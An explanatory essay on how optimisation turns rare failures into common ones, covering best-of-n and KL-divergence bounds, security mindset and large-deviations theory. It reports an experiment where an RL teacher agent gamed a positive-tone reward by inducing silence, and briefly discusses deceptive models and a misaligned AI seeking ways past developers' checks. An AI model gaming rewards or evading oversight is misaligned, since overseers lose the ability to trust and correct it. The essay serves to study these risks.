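# How optimisation turns rare failures into common ones, and how to judge when it will

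## The claim that optimisation magnifies rare failures

A system that fails once in a million cases that arise by chance is reliable enough for most purposes. But many systems are also exposed to cases found by a search, as when an attacker tries inputs until one breaks the software, or a training procedure pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score. The one-in-a-million rate may not apply to these cases, because a search does not pick cases in proportion to how common they are.

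The claim that searches of this kind turn rare failures into common ones has circulated among AI safety researchers since June 2018, when Scott Garrabrant made it in a short post, *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018). Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, argued from two small examples with random numbers, one about a small probability and one about a small error in the target.

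### The terms

Optimisation here means any process that searches over options and favours those that score highly, whether by sampling, training or planning. In a hypothetical example, a firm uses a program to write replies to its customers, and once in a million replies the program promises a refund that the firm does not owe. A second program scores replies for helpfulness. For each customer, the first program writes a thousand drafts, and the firm sends the one with the highest score.

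The *base distribution* gives the probability of each possible reply before any selection. The *failure set* is the set of replies with the false promise, and its base probability, *p*, is one in a million. *Best-of-n* means drawing *n* options from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest score; the firm uses best-of-1,000. If the scorer happens to rate refunds highly, the firm may find the false promise in one sent reply out of 2,000. *Amplification* is the failure probability after optimisation divided by the failure probability before it, which here is 500. It would be below one if the scorer marked false promises down. *Selection pressure* is how far the optimised distribution departs from the base distribution, regardless of the effect on failures. It can be expressed as a ratio of probabilities, in bits, or as KL divergence, a standard measure of how different one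 probability distribution is from another.

The helpfulness score is a *proxy*, a quantity that the search optimises in place of the true value that people care about. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how organised systems solve hard problems reliably, defines Goodhart's law as the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once something optimises the proxy directly. Nobody at the firm wants false refunds, so its search goes wrong only by accident. A customer who tries thousands of wordings to extract a refund is doing *adversarial optimisation*, which is search aimed at the failure itself or at something that only the failure achieves.

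### Garrabrant's argument

Garrabrant was answering the complaint that if the world is at stake and time is short, the field needs scientists who run experiments. MIRI did a great deal of pure mathematics, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, talked about proving that AI systems have desirable properties. Garrabrant opened with a number puzzle for which a scientist's rough estimate is good enough, and he accepted the complaint for an asteroid, a plague or global warming. He rejected it for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, arguing that optimisation changes which differences in probability matter.

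As a very rough approximation, he said, a scientist is good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, while a mathematician is good at telling 99.99% from 100%. When nothing selects among the cases, the mathematician's skill adds little, because anyone who knows that 99.99% of cases are safe can treat the next one as safe and almost always be right. But a strong search may end up in the remaining 0.01%, and then someone who cannot tell 99.99% from 100% cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

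His first example takes a million independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let any number above 4 count as a failure. A single draw exceeds 4 with probability of about 0.003%. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the chance of landing more than 4 away from zero in either direction; the slip does not affect the argument.) Now keep the largest of the million. It exceeds 4 unless every single draw falls short, so the probability of failure is

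$$1-(1-0.0000317)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-2\times 10^{-14}.$$

On average, about 32 of the million draws exceed 4, and a single one is enough to cause a failure. The failure probability is therefore practically one, so amplification has reached its maximum of about 32,000. Much smaller searches also make failure far more likely. The largest of 1,000 draws exceeds 4 about 3% of the time, the largest of 10,000 about 27%, and the largest of 100,000 about 96%.

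The example is also the most favourable case for the claim. The score is the number itself, and the failures are the highest numbers, so every failing option outscores every safe one. If we kept the smallest draw instead of the largest, the selection would be just as severe, but the chance that the draw exceeds 4 would be practically nothing. The example shows that optimisation can make a rare failure nearly certain, but whether it does so in a given system depends on how the failures score relative to the safe options.

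The other example concerns the target of the search. Draw *n* numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, and keep whichever lies furthest from 0.499. The point 0.499 is almost in the middle, but 1 is slightly further from it than 0 is. Any draw above 0.998 is therefore further away than every draw near 0, and if even one such draw turns up, the choice lands near 1. The chance that none turns up is 0.998 to the power *n*. In that event all the draws lie between 0 and 0.998, an interval with 0.499 at its exact centre, so the choice is equally likely to fall at either end. Hence

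$$P(\text{choice lands near } 0)=\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.998^{\,n}.$$

Move the reference point from 0.499 to 0.501 and the two ends change places.

| Number of draws | Lands near 0, reference point 0.499 | Lands near 0, reference point 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 51% |
| 500 | 18% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 0.002% | 99.998% |

Changing the target hardly affects the outcome with ten draws but decides it with 5,000. With the million draws that Garrabrant used, the exceptions have a probability below one in 10<sup>869</sup>. He describes this as a steep phase shift, in which strong optimisation sends things on one side of a threshold to one extreme and things on the other side to the opposite extreme. An engineer who tested both targets with ten draws at a time would need several thousand trials to distinguish the table's 49% from its 51% with any confidence, and would have little warning of what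 happens at 5,000 draws.

The example is weaker than it looks as evidence that the flip does harm. Someone who wanted the number furthest from 0.501 but typed 0.499 by mistake gets a number near 1 instead of one near 0. Measured by distance from 0.501, the loss is a trivial 0.002. The flip is serious only if 0 and 1 differ in some way that the score leaves out, for instance if one is safe and the other is not.

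The reason for the small loss is general. Write *S* for the score and *V* for the true value, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε on any option at all. Let *s* be the option with the highest score and *v* the option with the highest true value. Then

$$V(s)\;\ge\;S(s)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;S(v)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;V(v)-2\varepsilon,$$

and even a perfect optimiser of the score gives up at most 2ε of true value. The trouble is that people rarely know such a limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the ways in which AI might bring about human extinction, separates an error with a known limit across every available option from an error that merely looks small on tested examples. The latter may be much larger on the options that optimisation reaches. Most measured error rates are of that kind, because people measure them on the cases they have.

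Garrabrant closed with three clarifications. Adversarial optimisation makes small failure probabilities large, but he thought that any optimisation drastically disturbs small probabilities and small errors. He thought the field needs scientists but also needs more than scientists, and that scientists should pay some attention to how mathematicians think. Finally, he wanted a deep formal understanding, like the one engineers have of steam engines and rockets, rather than certainty that an AI system will be safe, which he considered an impossibly high standard. This demand drew objections about whether proof and understanding are the same thing.

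The note about optimisation in general matters most when assessing a real system, but it needs careful reading because optimisation can change a small probability without raising it. For example, keeping the smallest of several draws makes rare large values even rarer.

### Roots in computer security

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) distinguishes random failures from selected ones in computer security. Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will, represents the ordinary engineer's problem, where things break by accident. Satan's computer is a network under an enemy's control, and its answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

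One of their cases is a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could keep working while the mainframes were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. A card with one customer's account number and another's PIN would hardly ever arise by accident, so years of normal use might not have exposed the flaw.

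Their main subject was cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to establish who they are talking to. Experts have missed flaws in these protocols for years, even though a protocol may have only two to five messages. Denning and Sacco proposed one in 1982 that let the recipient of a message remove its outer encryption, re-encrypt the contents for a third party and impersonate the original sender. Nobody noticed the flaw for twelve years. Needham himself helped design another protocol in 1978, and seventeen years passed before Gavin Lowe found an attack on it. These cases don't establish how often such flaws occur, but they show that expert reading and long use can both miss a failure that an opponent needs to find only once.

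This work demands a habit of mind that Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, named the security mindset. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, wrote that good engineering involves thinking about how things can be made to work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how they can be made to fail. His example is a toy ant farm that comes with a card to post to the maker, who then mails the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier found it interesting that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

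Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, applied the idea to AI in two fictional dialogues published in November 2017, seven months before Garrabrant's post. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional asks a philanthropist to imagine a program that takes in one kilobyte at a time. Of its about 10<sup>2400</sup> possible inputs, 10<sup>100</sup> make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understands the program may find one. When the philanthropist concludes that the difficulty lies in facing a clever enemy, the professional calls that almost right but says that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part".

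Garrabrant later made the same point in his note on optimisation in general, but the two numerical examples differ in scale. Here *p* is 10<sup>-2300</sup>, so no feasible best-of-n search would find the failure. The adversary succeeds by reasoning about how the program works, which is a far more powerful search than drawing at random and keeping the best. An argument that one kind of search is dangerous does not automatically apply to the other.

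Yudkowsky also divided the security mindset into two skills. The first, which he called ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. An ordinary paranoid who worries about theft of the password file hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key somewhere else. The deeper skill is to remove the assumption that the defence rests on. For example, a system can store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that it can check a password against but cannot practically turn back into the password. A thief who reads the file then still has no password to type in. The dialogue also explains why seven hidden keys are not much better than two. The chances of obtaining each key are not independent, because an attacker who has obtained two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. Multiplying the small failure probabilities of several defences together can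 therefore badly underestimate the chance that a search will defeat them all.

This does not imply that every product needs such care. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky's professional concedes that companies routinely fix the bugs that trouble a significant fraction of users and then ship, leaving holes that appear only under adverse optimisation. She does not think this is the wrong decision for software that is offline, handles no money or valuable data and cannot injure anyone.

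Rob Bensinger read Garrabrant's post as an attempt to state the core claim of these dialogues more explicitly. He was replying to Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, who accepted the argument for a machine vastly more intelligent than people but pointed out that people optimise against one another all the time, and keep each other in check without a deep understanding of how humans work. Bensinger answered that robustness requires the same approach against human and superhuman search, and that the difference is how much harm a failure does. Shah's observation doesn't change the arithmetic, but it is a reminder that the strength of the search and the harm from a failure vary enormously from one setting to another.

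*Odds Law* formalises the same distinction between chance and search for automated checkers. It compares how often a checker accepts right answers with how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of the wrong answers that a careless writer produces. The ratio is 95, so acceptance is good evidence that an answer is right. But if a writer optimising for acceptance finds wrong answers that the checker always accepts, and produces only those when it is wrong, the ratio falls to 0.95 and acceptance is no longer evidence that an answer is right. The paper therefore defines robustness by the highest rate at which any writer could get wrong answers accepted.

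### The questions to answer

To judge whether a small failure probability will stay small, a reader can work through six questions in order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. How far could selection raise the probability? Best-of-1,000 and an attacker who understands the code are very different searches. If the failure would still be negligible after the largest rise that the search could produce, the inquiry can stop.
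2. Does the search favour the failure? Keeping the largest draw made a number above 4 nearly certain, and keeping the smallest made it all but impossible.
3. How does the score err? It may be slightly off everywhere, or accurate almost everywhere and wildly wrong in a few places.
4. How near do failures lie to ordinary inputs? A search that starts from an ordinary input and moves in small steps will reach a nearby failure long before a remote one.
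5. What can testing show? Trials on ordinary cases, or under a weak search, may look the same for a system that holds up under a strong search and one that does not.
6. Which safeguard fits? One can limit the search, repair the score or, as with the hashed passwords, redesign the system so that the failure is no longer there to find.

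## How much selection can raise a failure probability

A one-in-a-million failure can become common without any optimisation, through accumulation, just because a system has many parts or runs many times. Suppose an app needs a dozen outside services, each of which works 95% of the time, independently of the rest. All twelve work at once only 0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 54% of the time, so the app is down nearly half the time although nothing selects for failure. If each service instead failed once in a million times, the app would fail about 12 times in a million.

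Selection changes the failure rate of a single reply, while accumulation only adds up the risk over many replies. The two are easy to confuse because the same formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, gives the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent uses or among *n* drafts. With *p* at one in a million and *n* at a million, that chance is 63%. If the firm in the refund example sends a million customers its program's first draft, it should expect one false promise among the million replies. It should expect about 632,000 if it writes a million drafts for every customer and its scorer always ranks a false promise first. The limits in this section apply to a single reply, so the chance of a failure over a year of use also depends on how many replies are sent.

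### Best-of-n

Suppose that failures outscore everything else. The winner of best-of-n is then safe only if all *n* draws are safe, so

$$P(\text{winner is a failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a failure with a base probability of one in a million, this gives:

| Drafts per reply | Chance that the winner is a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
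| 3,000,000 | 95% |

When *n* is well below 1/*p*, the result is close to *np*, so doubling the number of drafts roughly doubles the risk. Failure becomes more likely than not at about 693,000 drafts. The normal draws in *Optimization Amplifies* follow the same formula.

The formula assumes the worst possible ranking, with failures at the top. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that an option at any rank wins. Let *a* be the base probability of drawing an option that scores no higher than this one, and *b* the base probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower. If no two options tie, the option wins with probability *a*<sup>*n*</sup> − *b*<sup>*n*</sup>, which is the probability that all *n* draws score no higher than the option, minus the probability that they all score strictly lower. A single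 failure at the top of the ranking has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 − *p*, which gives the formula above.

Their result also shows how much any option can gain. By ordinary algebra,

$$a^n-b^n=(a-b)\left(a^{n-1}+a^{n-2}b+\dots+b^{n-1}\right)\le n(a-b).$$

The long bracket has *n* terms, each at most 1, and *a* − *b* is the option's base probability. Best-of-n therefore multiplies any option's probability by at most *n*.

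### A limit on the ratio

This kind of limit is useful for any search, not only best-of-n. If a search makes no option more than *C* times as likely, then adding up the options in the failure set gives a failure probability of at most *C* times *p*. For best-of-n, *C* is *n*, so the firm with its thousand drafts can be sure that at most one reply in a thousand contains a false promise. The rate it found, one in 2,000, is half that maximum.

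To rely on this limit, the firm needs to know only *p* and the number of drafts, not which replies are failures or how the scorer ranks them. If *p* were one in a trillion, best-of-1,000 could not raise the rate above one in a billion, and if the failure were mild, the firm could stop investigating.

The ratio bound is also the tightest of its kind. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) gives a measure of divergence that equals the logarithm of the largest ratio, and the largest ratio for a single option is the same as the largest for any set of options. So for the smallest *C* that fits a given search, some set of options comes arbitrarily close to being *C* times as likely, though that set may not include the failures. The bound is uninformative once *C* reaches 1/*p*, since a probability can't exceed 1. Some designs fix *C* in advance, such as quantilisers, which pick at random from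 a top-ranked share of the options.

### A limit on KL divergence

Developers of language models usually limit something else. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to give answers that score highly on a measure built from people's preferences. As *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains, developers commonly subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, and often adjust its strength to hold the divergence near a target. Write *P*(*x*) for the base probability of an option *x* and *Q*(*x*) for its probability after optimisation. The KL divergence is

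$$K=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

This is an average, taken over what the optimised system produces, of the logarithm of how much likelier each option has become.

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, show in two steps how *K* limits the probability of any event. Sort the options into failures and non-failures, and ignore every other difference between them. Ignoring differences can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so it can't raise the divergence. If *q* is the failure probability after optimisation, then

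$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;K.$$

The other step is to expand the logarithms. The sum *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*) never falls below −ln 2, and the term −(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*) is never negative. Dropping what can be dropped leaves *q* ln(1/*p*) − ln 2 ≤ *K*, and therefore

$$q\;\le\;\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

For a one-in-a-million failure, ln(1/*p*) is 13.8, so a limit of ten nats caps the failure probability at 10.7 divided by 13.8, or 77%. Solving the earlier inequality exactly lowers the cap to 76%. An optimiser can reach this cap by making every failure about 763,000 times as likely and everything else about a quarter as likely.

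A limit of ten nats still lets an optimiser raise a one-in-a-million failure to a probability of at least 72%. This is possible because *K* is an average of log ratios, which can stay moderate while a few ratios are enormous. Suppose that an optimiser tosses a biased coin, fails on purpose if it lands heads, and otherwise behaves exactly as the base distribution does. Always failing would give a *K* of 13.8 nats and always behaving normally would give zero, and the mixture's *K* is at most the weighted average of the two. The coin can therefore land heads at least 72% of the time within the ten-nat limit. If instead no option could become more than e<sup>10</sup> (about 22,000) times as likely, the failure probability would stay below 2.3%. The failure probability allowed by a KL limit grows roughly in proportion to the limit, whereas the probability allowed by a ratio limit of e<sup>*K*</sup>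 shrinks exponentially as *K* falls below 13.8.

The gap widens for rarer failures. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, studied how many examples a classifier needs to keep working when the data shift by a limited amount. As *p* gets smaller under a fixed KL limit *K*, the highest reachable failure probability shrinks only like *K*/ln(1/*p*). They compared this with the Cressie–Read divergences, a family with an order *k* that turns into KL as *k* falls to 1. For any fixed order above 1, the highest reachable probability shrinks much faster, like *p* to the power 1 − 1/*k*, which is the square root of *p* at order 2.

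| Limit on the optimiser | Highest failure probability, *p* = one in a million | Highest failure probability, *p* = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| No option more than e<sup>10</sup> times as likely | 2.2% | 0.0000022% |
| Cressie–Read divergence of order 2 at most 10 | 0.45% | 0.00045% |
| KL divergence at most 10 nats | 76% | 39% |

The figure of 10 means something different in each row, so the fair comparison is across each row, from left to right. Making the failure a million times rarer divides the worst case by a million under the ratio limit and by a thousand under the order-2 limit, but only by about two under the KL limit.

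A limit on total variation distance is even weaker than a limit on KL. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any set of options. Limiting that change to one percentage point still lets any failure reach a probability of at least 1%, even if the base distribution never produced it. Under a finite KL limit, an option with a base probability of zero stays at zero.

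How much a failure probability can rise also depends on how the optimiser reached its divergence. Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, but Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper bound. With a fair coin and a score that favours heads, for example, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is close to the truth when *n* is modest and each possible output is very unlikely, as with long pieces of text. For best-of-1,000 it gives 5.9 nats. If we knew only that divergence, we couldn't rule out a one-in-a-million failure rising to 48%, but best-of-1,000 can't raise it above 0.1%.

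*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) covers the measures between these two by giving an upper limit on the Rényi divergence of best-of-n. Like the Cressie–Read family, Rényi divergence has an order, and higher orders give large ratios more weight. At order 1, Rényi divergence is KL, and the limit is the formula above. As the order goes to infinity, the limit rises to ln *n*, the logarithm of the ratio limit.

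A developer who uses a KL penalty can sometimes derive a ratio limit too. Suppose training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues give the ideal result, which multiplies each option's base probability by e<sup>score/β</sup> and then rescales the probabilities so that they total 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, no option's probability grows by more than a factor of e<sup>1/β</sup>. With β at 0.1, that factor is again about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million failure can't exceed 2.2%. This limit depends on training reaching the ideal result and on the score having a known ceiling. Without a ceiling, the ratio may have no limit, so heavy-tailed error in the score needs separate treatment.

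### What a model did with ten nats

Cohen and colleagues tested a KL limit on a real language model. Their agent played a teacher in a chat and earned a reward whenever the student's reply had a positive tone. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and was also the agent's base distribution. Each chat ran to 256 tokens (word fragments), and the agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole chat.

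With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so a long mutual silence earned a high total reward. The agent used much of its budget near the start to establish the pattern. Continuing the silence then used almost none, because Mixtral already assigns a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. With 10 nats, the agent only partly succeeded, but still used most of its budget trying. When GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher as better than the 10-nat teacher about 85% of the time.

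The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 training conversations had a teacher who kept saying nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent stayed within ten nats of Mixtral but moved more than ten nats from the people Mixtral imitates. A model trained to imitate people can't predict with certainty what they would do in a strange situation, so it gives some probability to things they would never do. The researchers also proved a version of this for an idealised imitator. In an unprecedented situation, an agent can get close to the highest possible reward while staying fairly near the imitator. The KL divergence this requires depends mainly on how briefly one can describe the reward and the situation, and it grows only extremely slowly with more training data.

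The experiment was small, with three agents at 20 nats and three at 10, after the researchers dropped a fourth at 10 that had learned too little. A rude silence is also much less serious than a catastrophe. But the result is a practical reason to measure *p* in the model that the optimiser starts from, because the failure rate of the people whom the model imitates may be far too low an estimate.

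The total divergence matters more than the divergence per token. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the chats but kept the total budget the same, each token had a smaller share of the budget, yet silence became no rarer, and with 20 nats it became more frequent. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to ten nats over 1,000 tokens, so a developer who looks only at the per-token figure might wrongly think the model has hardly changed.

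### Selection in bits

Suppose that an optimiser makes failure certain and changes nothing else, so that the failures keep their relative frequencies. Each failure is then exactly 1/*p* times as likely as before. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, note that in this case the divergence is ln(1/*p*) at every order, so the KL measure and the ratio measure agree. To convert nats into bits, divide by ln 2. Making a failure certain therefore takes

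$$\log_2(1/p)\ \text{bits}$$

of selection, and no optimiser can do it with less. Each bit corresponds to one halving of the possibilities, as in a guessing game where every yes-or-no answer rules out half of what remains. Twenty answers can pick out one item in a million, and forty can pick out one in a trillion.

| Base probability of failure | Bits to make it certain | Drafts for an even chance of failure under best-of-n |
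|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10 | 693 |
| One in a million | 20 | 693,000 |
| One in a billion | 30 | 693 million |
| One in a trillion | 40 | 693 billion |

Reducing a system's failure rate from one in a million to one in a trillion makes random failures a million times rarer, but it only doubles the number of bits of selection needed to make the system fail, from about 20 to about 40.

The ratio limit is also easy to apply in bits, because each bit of selection, counted by the largest ratio, can at most double the failure probability. A one-in-a-million failure needs about 20 bits to become certain. Best-of-1,000 supplies about 10, which can raise the probability to at most about 0.1%, as before. Under a KL limit of 10 bits, the same failure could reach 55%.

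The right-hand column of the table shows why bits should not be read as a measure of computing. Each extra bit doubles the number of drafts that blind sampling needs, so making a failure a million times rarer means a million times more work for that kind of search. Other searches need much less. Suppose a failure happens only if 20 coin flips all land heads, which has a probability of about one in a million. A search that flips all 20 coins, checks for failure and starts again needs about a million rounds on average. A search that can keep each head and re-flip only the tails needs about 40 flips. Both supply 20 bits. With 40 coins, the first search needs about a trillion rounds and the second needs about 80 flips.

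The faster search works because it gets feedback on whether it is getting closer. A thief guessing a random 40-bit password gets no such feedback if the system only answers right or wrong, and has to try about half a trillion passwords on average. An attacker who has already worked out a flaw doesn't need to search at all. In the program from Yudkowsky's dialogue, one input in 10<sup>2300</sup> causes misbehaviour, so selecting such an input takes about 7,600 bits. That is less than a kilobyte, and an attacker who knows the flaw can supply it all by typing in the bad input.

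### The least surprising route to a failure

Large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that deals with how quickly the chances of extreme events fall, illustrates this selection. When a rare failure happens, it tends to happen in the least unlikely way. Suppose a bank makes 100 loans, each with an independent 10% chance of default, and fails if 50 or more borrowers default. The chance of this is about 6 in 10<sup>24</sup>. If the bank did fail, there would almost certainly be 50 or 51 defaults and not 60, because each extra default makes the outcome about nine times less likely. Exactly 50 defaults would account for 89% of such failures.

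If a gang of fraudsters can choose some of the applicants, they need only about 40 bad borrowers beyond the 10 the bank would get anyway, even though the odds against an accidental failure are 10<sup>23</sup> to one. If the bank doubles in size to 200 loans and fails at 100 defaults, the chance of an accidental failure falls to about 3 in 10<sup>46</sup>, roughly the square of the old chance, but the number of extra bad borrowers the gang needs only doubles, from 40 to 80.

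Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory*, review how to find the least unlikely route in more complicated systems. Their basic case is a system that follows fixed rules but also gets small random pushes. Let ε be the strength of this noise. The probability of a failure is then roughly

$$p\approx e^{-S/\varepsilon},$$

where *S*, the action, adds up the squares of the pushes needed along the route to the failure, for the route that needs least. Taking logarithms, ln(1/*p*) is about *S*/ε, so the cheapest route also gives the approximate number of nats needed to make the failure certain. When the noise is weak, this one route, which physicists call the instanton, outweighs all the others together. Finding it is itself an optimisation problem, and Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden connect it to optimal control, the mathematics of steering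 a system to a goal at the lowest cost.

Rogue waves are a physical example. *Experimental Evidence of Hydrodynamic Instantons* (2019) applies the theory to a flume, a long tank with a wave maker at one end. Many starting waves could produce an extremely high wave further down the tank, but one starting shape accounts for most of the probability of such a wave.

An attacker who could push the system in the same places as the noise, and who wanted to push as little as possible, would take the same route, which is the most likely route to failure. A method for computing rare accidents can therefore also find attacks. But making accidents rarer may not make the attack any harder. If engineers halve the noise, a failure probability of one in a million becomes roughly one in a trillion, and the selection needed doubles from 20 bits to 40. The action *S* stays the same, so the attacker needs the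 same pushes as before.

An attacker may also be able to cause a failure in ways that random noise never would. The criminal who defrauded the British bank made a mismatched card by rewriting one account number. He did not have to imitate any sequence of accidents, so the number of bits that measures how unlikely the card was as an accident does not measure how hard it was for him to make.

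## Whether the optimiser favours, ignores or avoids the failure

A failure probability of one in a million can mean that one option in a million fails, as with the refund program, where one draft in a million contains the false promise. It can also mean that an engineer thinks there is one chance in a million that a failing option exists at all. Optimisation amplifies the first probability but not the second, because a search can find a failing option only if one exists.

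### Shares and doubts

The number puzzle at the start of *Optimization Amplifies* is about doubt. The goal is to find a whole number larger than 1 that contains only the digits 0 and 1 in every base from 2 up to some limit. The smallest is 3 for bases 2 and 3, 4 for bases 2 to 4, and 82,000 for bases 2 to 5. (In base 5, 82,000 is 10111000.) Nobody knows whether such a number exists for bases 2 to 6.

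A scientist would estimate as follows. At most 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers have *n* digits in base 6 that are all 0s and 1s. Each has at least *n* digits in base 5, and if those digits behave as though they were random, each is a 0 or a 1 with probability 2/5. The expected number of successes of length *n* is therefore no more than about

$$2^n\times\left(\tfrac{2}{5}\right)^n = 0.8^n,$$

even before considering bases 3 and 4. Garrabrant reports that a check of all numbers up to 2,000 digits found nothing. If those are digits in base 6, the estimates for all longer numbers add up to less than one in 10<sup>193</sup>. Garrabrant would rather stake the world on there being no such number than accept a 1% chance of destroying it.

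The post doesn't explain why the scientist's estimate is good enough, but a later reviewer did. Either the number exists or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, "creating a superintelligence won't change that fact". The tiny probability describes our ignorance about a fixed fact, whereas the 0.003% in the example with normal draws describes how often a large number turns up. The reviewer added that some bets about AI alignment might be as good as the scientist's. The reviewer also thought the puzzle made the opposite point from the one Garrabrant wanted, which is a little unfair, since Garrabrant sided with the scientist on this puzzle.

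Many real estimates of failure combine uncertainty about whether a flaw exists with the share of inputs that would trigger it. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a program has no failing inputs, and thinks that if it has any, they make up one input in 10,000. A random input then fails with probability one in a million. If an attacker tries a million random inputs, they are practically certain to hit the flaw if it exists and cannot succeed if it doesn't, so the probability of a failure rises only to about 1%. If the engineer instead knew that one input in a million fails, the same attack would succeed 63% of the time. No search can raise the probability of failure above the probability that a failing option exists within its reach. The engineer's 1% also doesn't average out over many copies of the program, since either all of them have the flaw or none do.

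### Shlegeris's distinction

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris discussed the objection that a predicted disaster is far-fetched. If a powerful process appears to select for such disasters, he wrote, the sceptic has to argue that there is no such selection, that no bad action exists, or that the bad actions are too hard to find. A small failure probability will therefore become a large one only if failing options exist among those the search can reach, the score favours them, and the search is strong enough to find them.

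Shlegeris distinguished being optimised against from drawing from a mostly bad set of possibilities. His example came from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, where Hubinger and colleagues argued that training has more ways to arrive at a deceptive model than at a robustly aligned one. That claim concerns how common deceptive models are. If half of the models that training might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be a half, because training isn't optimising against its developers.

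He admitted that he had confused the two arguments until just before he wrote the post. A misaligned AI that is already running may look for a way past its developers' checks, so blocking only some of its strategies achieves very little. Stochastic gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting it in small steps towards a better score, isn't directed at producing a harmful model. If a few harmful models could get through training, the risk depends on how common they are, because a model that training never produces can't look for a way past the checks.

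Suppose one training run in a million produces a harmful model, and harmful models score no better in training than the others. The risk from a single run is then at most one in a million, even if a harmful model would certainly do damage once running.

The correction depends on harmful models scoring no better than the others. Gradient descent favours models that score well, whether or not they are harmful, and a model that exploits mistakes in the scoring may score very well.

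### Above, level or below

Suppose one draft in 100 is a failure and a firm uses best-of-n. The table gives the chance that the winning draft is a failure under each of four scorers. In the "level" column, failures and safe drafts have the same spread of scores. In the last column, one draft in 1,000 is excellent, and failures score below the excellent drafts but above all the rest.

| Drafts | Failures score above all safe drafts | Level | Below all safe drafts | Below only the excellent drafts |
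|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 1 in 10<sup>200</sup> | 57% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% | 1 in 10<sup>2,000</sup> | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 1% | 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup> | 0.005% |

When failures score below every safe draft, a failure can win only if all the drafts are failures, so the failure rate falls very quickly as drafts are added. In the last column, the failure rate rises to a peak of about 72% at 239 drafts and then falls. A firm that tested this scorer with 10 drafts and with 100 would conclude that more selection means more failures, which would be wrong at 10,000 drafts.

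Training divides in the same way. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question, an automatic checker accepts or rejects each one, and training shifts probability towards the answers that beat the group's average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the checker makes mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of a wrong answer, and let *J* be the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their simplest model,

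$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right apart from *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* settles the direction. Wrong answers die out if *J* is above zero, show no tendency either way at zero, and take over below zero. A checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.5. Training with it takes about twice as long as with a perfect checker but ends in the same place. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model on Python tasks and corrupted its rewards by known amounts, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of *J*, as the equation predicts.

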